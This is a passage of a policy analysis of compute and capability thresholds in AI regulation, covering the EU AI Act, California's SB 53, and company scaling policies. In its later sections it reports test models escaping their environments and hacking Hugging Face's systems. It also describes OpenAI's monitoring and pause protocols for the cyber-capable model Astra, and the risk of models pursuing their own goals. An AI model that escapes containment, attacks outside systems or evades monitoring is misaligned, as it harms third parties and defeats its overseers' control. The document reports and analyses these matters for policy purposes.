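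A provider can use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or it can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip running at half its peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second comes to about 10^23 operations. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

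Unlike the American chip rules, the guidelines count all operations equally, regardless of the numbers' bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic has the same total under the AI Act, even though each operation uses fewer computing resources.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model, including any data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count the compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer could exploit this by publishing its data before training on it, though competitors would then have the data too. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic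 data, so the same model could have a lower total in California.

Failed runs are harder to count. The Commission leaves out experiments that helped only "through lessons learnt by humans", but it has no specific rule for a run that a developer abandons and restarts. Suppose a developer gives up after 6 × 10^24 operations, starts again from random values and finishes in 7 × 10^24. Together the runs used 1.3 × 10^25, but if the first contributed only lessons for the engineers, the developer counts 7 × 10^24 and stays below the threshold. If it loads the parameters from the abandoned run into the new one, it must count both, because the Commission includes the compute behind any existing parameters that go into a model. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would instead look partly at what a developer spent on computing for all its models over the previous year, which CSIS suggests may be a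 way to include the experiments that precede a final run.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute, because the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training, later stages usually add only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model), and recounting after every adjustment is impractical. But they also report that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A count that leaves out these improvements, which take little compute, will understate what the model can do.

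The argument from small percentages has also weakened since then, because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. SB 53 lists reinforcement learning among the things to count. Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should presumably count the compute used for both the attempts and the adjustments, since both contribute to the result. It does not need to count the compute used to train a separate grading model.

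The gap between compute and capability is largest in distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can end up nearly as capable as the teacher. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but its rule on synthetic data appears to include the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations, generating its outputs took 10^23 and training the student took 2 × 10^24, the student's total is 2.1 × 10^24, about a fifth of the EU threshold. The teacher is well over the threshold, but the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market. A developer that never releases the teacher may have no duties for it, unless the Commission treats using it to train the student as internal use essential to a product, which counts as placing the teacher on the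 market.

New York's legislators tried to close this gap with the distillation tier in the first version of the RAISE Act. CSIS thinks they probably removed it because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule naming only distillation would not have covered. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* on the legal website Lawfare, suggests that California may have to add the teacher's compute to the student's, because otherwise a developer could train a large model and sell only the small one. Under SB 53, a company that trained a teacher above 10^26 would still be a frontier developer even if it never released that model, but it would have no duty to publish a report on the student. A company that distilled somebody else's model would escape these rules altogether.

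With continual learning, a developer keeps training a model after releasing it. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the life of the same model, so the compute total keeps growing. A model released at 7 × 10^24 that receives another 5 × 10^23 every month passes 10^25 in its seventh month. But the Act's preamble describes the total as covering work done "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that its count stopped on release day. No court has decided the point.

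The Commission wrote its guidelines without anticipating models designed by other models. It excludes exploratory research because people learn from it and then train the model differently. If an AI system runs the experiments, interprets them and writes the training recipe, no human has learnt from them, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply. A thousand experiments of 10^22 operations each would then add 10^25 operations to the total before the final run began. The Commission probably didn't intend to treat identical experiments differently according to who read the results, and it says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

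### Whose compute counts

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model with 500 billion parameters, which another firm trained on 40 trillion tokens. The original training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations (six times the parameters times the tokens). The company then fine-tunes the model on its own documents, running 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 23 days. At half their peak speed, the chips perform about 2 × 10^24 operations.

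If all the compute that went into the model counts under SB 53, the total is 1.22 × 10^26 operations and the company has trained a frontier model. If only the company's own compute counts, the total is a fiftieth of the threshold and the company has no duties under the law.

The act's wording supports both answers. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the definition of a frontier model includes compute for "the original training run" and for later changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". This suggests a cumulative count, which is also the interpretation in Curl and in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The company in the example has itself used only 2 ×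 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

The second reading seems slightly better. If the cumulative count settled the question, anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically be a frontier developer, and the words about what that person "has used" would add little beyond covering a developer that has started a large run but not finished it. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

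One of Curl's examples is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb took a Qwen model trained with more compute than the threshold and fine-tuned it for customer service, a cumulative count could make Airbnb a frontier developer. Because of its revenue, it would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Airbnb might not know that this duty applied, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the compute estimate also depends on the size of the training set. In the worked example, a training set of 30 trillion tokens instead of 40 would put the total below the threshold.

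Counting only a company's own compute would instead let some companies fine-tune open-weight models, offer the public something close to the frontier and owe nothing under SB 53. Curl's examples are Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and the companion-chatbot service Character.AI. This reading also leaves a gap for corporate groups. The act adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but not their compute, so one subsidiary could in principle train a model to 6 × 10^25 operations and another continue from there, and neither would reach 10^26.

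The act requires more than $500 million in revenue only for the framework and some other heavy duties, though Curl writes as though that condition covered the whole act. If compute is counted cumulatively, a small company that fine-tuned a frontier model would still have to publish a short report when it released the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 1047 would have avoided most of this dispute, because a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become its developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The company in the example would have been far below those thresholds. The EU also generally treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

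As a compromise, Curl proposes that California count compute cumulatively but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. This would exclude Airbnb and probably include Cursor, but it would replace an arithmetic problem with a vague standard, as Curl acknowledges. The California Department of Technology would have difficulty recommending it, because the act requires the department to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply to themselves before training starts. The department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, although Curl assumes that it can change the definition itself.

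## How fast compute thresholds date

The models on either side of a threshold of 10^26 operations will be different in 2030 from those in 2023. Developers spend more on training each year, so more models cross the threshold, including some that nobody considers dangerous. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less training, so models as capable as the ones that worried the drafters can end up below it. A threshold can therefore become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, and no single change to the number fixes both problems.

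### More models above the threshold

When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, nearly doubling every year.

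Models passed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 sooner. OpenAI's GPT-4 crossed it in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, and by June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

All these counts depend on outside estimates, because the leading labs usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic said in December 2026 that outsiders had been overestimating its training compute, so some of the counts are probably too high, though there is little doubt about the trend.

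Crossing the compute threshold in California puts a fairly light burden on a small company, since SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Center for Data Innovation still calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and says that a category of hundreds of models no longer singles out the few that warrant exceptional rules. That dilution seems the more serious problem, because an office that receives 200 safety reports will read each one less carefully than one that receives ten.

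### Strong models below the threshold

Better algorithms push the other way. A developer can select better training data, or design a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and then reach last year's performance with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every d months, then after t months a developer needs

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/d)

where C(0) is the compute needed at the start. Take a model that needs exactly 10^26 operations today. If d is 12, two years contain two halvings, and the same performance then takes a quarter of the compute. If d is 8, two years contain three halvings, and it takes an eighth.

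Estimates of d are rough. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) puts it at about eight months for 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. A newer but much shakier figure comes from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. Replying in December 2026 to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he guessed that techniques new in 2026 gave about three times as much effective compute. If that gain took a year, d is about 7.6 months.

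| Halving time d | Compute needed after 24 months | Months until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 |
| 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |

The 10^26 threshold is now 38 months old. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 12 months, a developer in December 2026 needs about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match what 10^26 would have achieved in October 2023. If it halves every 8 months, 3.7 × 10^24 is enough, which is below even the EU's threshold.

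Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which of Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier" a law uses. The threshold has to rise with training budgets to track the cutting edge, and fall as algorithms improve to track danger. SB 53 imposes duties about catastrophic risk, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of danger, but they chose a threshold that hardly any model had reached.

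Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses after training. A reasoning model produces long intermediate steps before it answers, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that much of its compute goes into answering each query. If a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then lets it run a hundred times longer on every hard question, the answers will often be better, but the total counted toward the legal threshold stays the same.

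Besides distillation, the think tank lists three ways to make a smaller model from a large one: quantization (storing the parameters with fewer digits), pruning (deleting parameters that matter little) and sparse upcycling (rebuilding a trained model so that it uses only part of itself at a time). All three start from the large model's own parameters, so a cumulative count like the EU's still includes the original training.

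### Anthropic's figures and the 10^25 proposal

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the state of the art, and some took considerably less, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN, citing a follow-up by McCandlish, notes that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training.

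McCandlish said "most", which allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train and that several of its Opus models took less. If so, SB 53 would still cover Anthropic as a frontier developer, but the company would not have to publish a report on any model below the threshold, however capable.

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish argues that much of the recent progress came from algorithms, that progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithms research, and that a threshold of 10^26 alone will miss strong models. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

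The main critic of the lower threshold is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October, he wrote on X that some ideas in "a new Anthropic-written safety bill" circulating in Congress could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he added that large labs can absorb the costs of such rules more easily than small ones, and that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

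An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. By the same rough calculation, 10^26 operations cost $110 million. The price per operation keeps falling, so start-ups may eventually be able to afford that too.

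The comparison with 10^27 was soon outdated, though. Four days after Sacks made it, Anthropic reported building leading models with less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

The effect on start-ups also depends on details of the bill beyond its compute threshold. If it imposed its costly duties only on large developers, as SB 53 does and as Anthropic's proposal would as McCandlish describes it, most start-ups would escape them. If it covered developers of any size and counted compute cumulatively, Sacks's fear would be realistic even for firms that train very little. Sacks pointed out in July that Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines had both built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

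Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic already employs people to write safety reports, and a rule that makes younger rivals do the same would not hurt it. Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of not wanting competition, invests in start-ups. McCandlish replies that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This is only a partial answer, because the extra reports are a small burden for a company of Anthropic's size. The disclosure is better evidence of good faith. Anthropic could have kept quiet and left many of its models outside the law, as chip makers did when an export threshold was too generous, and McCandlish accepts that publishing the figures puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

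### What California's law missed

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, none of this triggered California's SB 53, and the public learned of the OpenAI incident only because OpenAI revealed it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the OpenAI incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

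People disagree about why the law didn't apply, and the explanation matters because each one calls for a different amendment.

McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. That explanation can be right only if OpenAI's two models were below 10^26 operations, or if a lower threshold would have imposed some further duty.

OpenAI blames timing. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the incident happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, before any release. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It wants those incidents defined narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. These changes would leave the compute threshold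 as it is.

SB 53 suggests a simpler reason, since it makes losing control of a frontier model a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody would probably go unreported whether the compute threshold were 10^26 or 10^25 operations. So the July incident is weaker evidence against the threshold than McCandlish suggests, and stronger evidence that the drafters planned for the wrong kind of accident.

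On 18 November 2026, California published a review of its AI safety laws, which the state's Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The governor's office linked the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The agency recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing during training and development as well as at release. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

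Wider reporting and earlier testing would close the gap that OpenAI complained of, and a broader definition of an incident could also deal with the injury requirement. The review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which taken literally includes a two-person start-up as well as OpenAI. A bill implementing this would still need a trigger for its expensive parts, so legislators would again have to choose a number or a substitute for one. They may have to choose soon. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said in November that work with the legislature on the recommendations would start in January.

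### Ways to change the number

The EU AI Act has the quickest procedure of the current laws for updating its thresholds. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend them by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. In August 2026, two years after the Act came into force, the compute threshold was still 10^25.

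The Commission could use its power to amend the threshold to raise it, keeping the list of regulated models short, or to lower it, keeping up with better algorithms. Each choice would make the other problem worse. The right to contest the presumption partly resolves this, because it lets out models that have fallen far behind the most advanced ones. But officials have to judge every request, which is manageable with thirty models above the threshold and much harder with the 103 to 306 that Kumar and Manning forecast.

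California's legislators considered a power like the EU's but dropped it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an early version of SB 53 authorised the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so that the law would keep up with the technology. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of this power among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Those changes also raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. That leaves the Department of Technology's yearly report as the means of keeping the law up to date.

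Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the report as a remedy for "scope creep", in which more and more models cross the compute threshold. The report was not needed for that purpose. When the first one falls due on 1 January 2027, the more pressing complaint is that strong models stay below the threshold.

The procedure is also slow. If the department recommends a lower figure on that date and the Legislature agrees during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. With a halving time of 8 months, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 65% in those 12 months, so a figure that was right when the department chose it would be nearly three times too high when it took effect. A sensible legislature would base the figure on a forecast for the date it takes effect, as the American export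 officials did with computer speeds, though their forecasts were not very good.

New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, use the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. If California changes its figure, the others will keep theirs until somebody amends them, and the Center for Data Innovation expects the definitions to diverge. American export rules had the same problem within a single agency, which forgot for years to update some of its old limits on computer speed.

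Other drafters have let an agency update the threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed the Government Operations Agency to replace the bill's compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, with the original figures staying in force if the agency did nothing (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). A proposed ballot initiative, California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets its threshold at 10^26 or at whatever figure a new commission chooses. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but it can also take instructions from a governor who wants no regulation or one who wants a great deal. Opponents of SB 53 were presumably thinking of a governor who wants a great deal.

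### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A law could avoid amendments by defining its threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Under a fixed threshold, the number of newly covered models grows every year, but under this rule it stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 in their median forecast.

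A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far keeps the list of covered models short, but it can drop a model that is just as dangerous as before. Suppose the largest run used 10^27 operations, so the threshold is 10^26, and a company releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26. The company must test it and publish a safety plan. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the first company's model is no longer covered. A relative threshold makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, for example because nobody yet has defences against a new ability, but it makes little sense for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

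A threshold set relative to the largest training run requires somebody to know the size of that run, which companies don't publish. A developer also could not be sure in advance which side of the threshold it would be on, since that would depend on its competitors.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that labs measure progress by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no lab would cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki proposed voluntary limits, but a legislature could use the same measure.

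Loss thresholds would not go out of date the way compute thresholds do, because loss reflects improvements in algorithms, however few operations training takes. But loss doesn't capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which now gives them much of their skill at science and programming. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. A regulator would also have to specify the text used to test every lab's model so that the figures are comparable.

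The Center for Data Innovation would drop the single measure. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with industry to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. The updates could keep the definition current, provided the federal centre can measure those capabilities and the companies it consults do not steer its decisions.

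There is also a case for not hurrying. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages these risks for years. It describes a dilemma in which acting too soon can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. A compute threshold that officials can revise on a schedule is a reasonable response to this dilemma, if the revisions happen.

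### Replies from defenders of compute

Some readers took McCandlish's figures as very bad news for all compute thresholds. backslashN pointed to proposals for international agreements under which inspectors would monitor all large computing clusters. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic improvements public, on the assumption that nobody outside the monitored clusters has enough compute to use them dangerously. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, that assumption may soon be false, or may be already.

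Nesov's reply is the most useful defence in the exchange because it gives numbers. The threshold's usefulness depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and the most capable models are still the large ones. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest techniques are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. On these guesses, the American threshold is still roughly where a regulator worried about Fable-level models would want it. But SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a Fable 5 built with the new techniques would be right at the threshold, and halving the compute again would put it well below.

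The companies with the most chips also benefit from these efficiency gains, and they tend to use them to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones. The most advanced models therefore still use a great deal of compute, and a threshold that companies can calculate before training remains a workable way to identify them. McCandlish similarly concludes that compute is still an important foundation of AI research, and that the right response is to lower the threshold and add other measures to it.

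Heim and Koessler's defence, that compute is only a first filter and that tests of the model should follow, is harder to reconcile with the new figures. Excluding a dangerous model is a worse error for a first filter than including a harmless one, because later tests will clear the harmless model but nobody is obliged to test a model that the filter has excluded. Their argument therefore favours a low threshold with an easy route to exemption, which is close to what the EU has at 10^25. It gives much less support to a threshold of 10^26 that the state cannot lower for a particular model, however capable. The exemption only works if tests that both the company and the regulator trust can show what a given model is able to do.

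## Triggers based on what a model can do

The largest AI companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities before any legislature asked them to. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to what its models could do. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven companies had followed Anthropic's example by early 2026. These policies all began as voluntary promises, but they are the best record of how a capability tier works because the companies have had to apply them to real models.

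To define a capability tier, a drafter names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, sets the threshold at which a model counts as having it, and lists the duties that then apply.

### One tier, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI. Each has a High level and a Critical level. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, even if it never plans a release, because a model that can break into other people's computers is dangerous inside the company too.

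A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Neither description corresponds to a particular test score. OpenAI runs tests, and experts judge whether the results show the described ability, so the tier works more like Montana's "reasonable and proper" driving standard than a numerical speed limit.

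OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra showed large gains in programming and cybersecurity. The company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI then restricted Astra's network access, strengthened protection of its parameters, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training.

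Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave some idea of the burden. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The tier slowed the model's development but did not keep it off the market, since by November the research group Epoch AI was testing a public version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

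OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had the ability, which is a much weaker finding than showing that it did. Anthropic had taken the same precautionary approach to biological weapons. A law based on this approach must specify which finding triggers the duties. If a regulator must first prove that a model has the ability, the duties will often come too late. Requiring the company to disprove it would bring them in earlier, but would also cover some harmless models.

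### How the companies have rewritten their tiers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four levels and covered persuasion. In April 2025 the company cut the levels to two and moved persuasion into other policies, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, notes that the new text did not yet specify any responses to the Critical level. The 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

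Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. It sets a lower "alert threshold" in its tests, so that a worrying result prompts a closer look before a model reaches the level. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the full level. Its framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them.

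Anthropic has changed its policy most. The original grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones as a model passed each capability threshold. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pause. Anthropic still promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025, which include filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the stronger measures, such as security that can withstand hackers working for most governments, as industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

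The company's main reason was that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and that a single company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because of the change to the pause commitment, but came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a commitment the company would not honour.

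The change to the threshold for AI research is harder to defend. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, the company announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with what had been the next level up, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If a model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The company no longer commits to doing so.

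The new threshold may well track danger better than the old one. But a threshold that a company can move as its models approach it doesn't constrain the company much, and Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard exists to stop them.

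### Capability in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also uses capability as a trigger, applying its heaviest duties to models with "high-impact capabilities". Unlike the companies' tiers, the definition in Article 3(64) names no dangerous ability. A model qualifies if it is about as capable as the most advanced models, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which abilities would let a model help someone build a weapon. The definition has the same weakness as a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run, because a model can stop qualifying as better models appear, without becoming any safer.

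The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it to consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The criterion on test results includes autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and the tools a model can use. Under the criterion on reach, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so the Commission could designate a fairly ordinary model partly because it is popular.

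The annex does not specify how much weight each criterion carries. The Montana Supreme Court objected to the same omission in the state's speed statute, though a company that the Commission designates has more protection than a driver stopped at the roadside. The company can argue its case before it is designated, and after six months it can request a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Company tiers come into EU law at the next stage, through the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must write its own risk tiers for biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, be defined by what a model can do and include at least one that the model has not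 reached. The company must also explain which safeguards each tier requires. The company therefore sets the boundaries of each tier, and officials check the result.

SB 53 has a similar structure. Large developers in California must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious legal department good reason to promise little. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document, so California could not necessarily have held the company to the pause commitment in its scaling policy. ARI's central complaint is that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

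### Releases held back without a written tier

In June 2026 the US government began restricting model releases based on its own view of what the models could do. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework, with government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. ARI nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing scheme, and an October analysis on Lawfare reached the same conclusion. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

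The best feature of this intervention is its speed. The Commerce Department needed a year to bring Nvidia's A800 chip under its rules because officials first had to write a new threshold. In June they withdrew two models within days, and no developer could have avoided the withdrawal by training with slightly less compute.

But a developer cannot plan for criteria it has never seen. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell which ability prompted the withdrawal, what changed in the 19 days before the models returned, or whether a rival's model would have been treated the same way. Stanko, the Montana driver, at least had a list of factors. Even an imprecise published tier would improve on this. If the department had named the ability it was worried about and the evidence that would settle the matter, Anthropic could have argued about the evidence, and Congress could have checked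 whether officials treated both companies alike. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a release, so that the consequences do not depend on politics.

Companies also hold models back without relying on a tier. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, saying that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

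### When the answer is 1.97

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research shows how hard it can be to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, even with a great deal of data. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, and if automated research, rather than extra staff or computing, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

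In its August risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident about this than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. At that rate, a year's work falls short of the threshold by about eleven days of normal progress, a smaller difference than anyone can measure.

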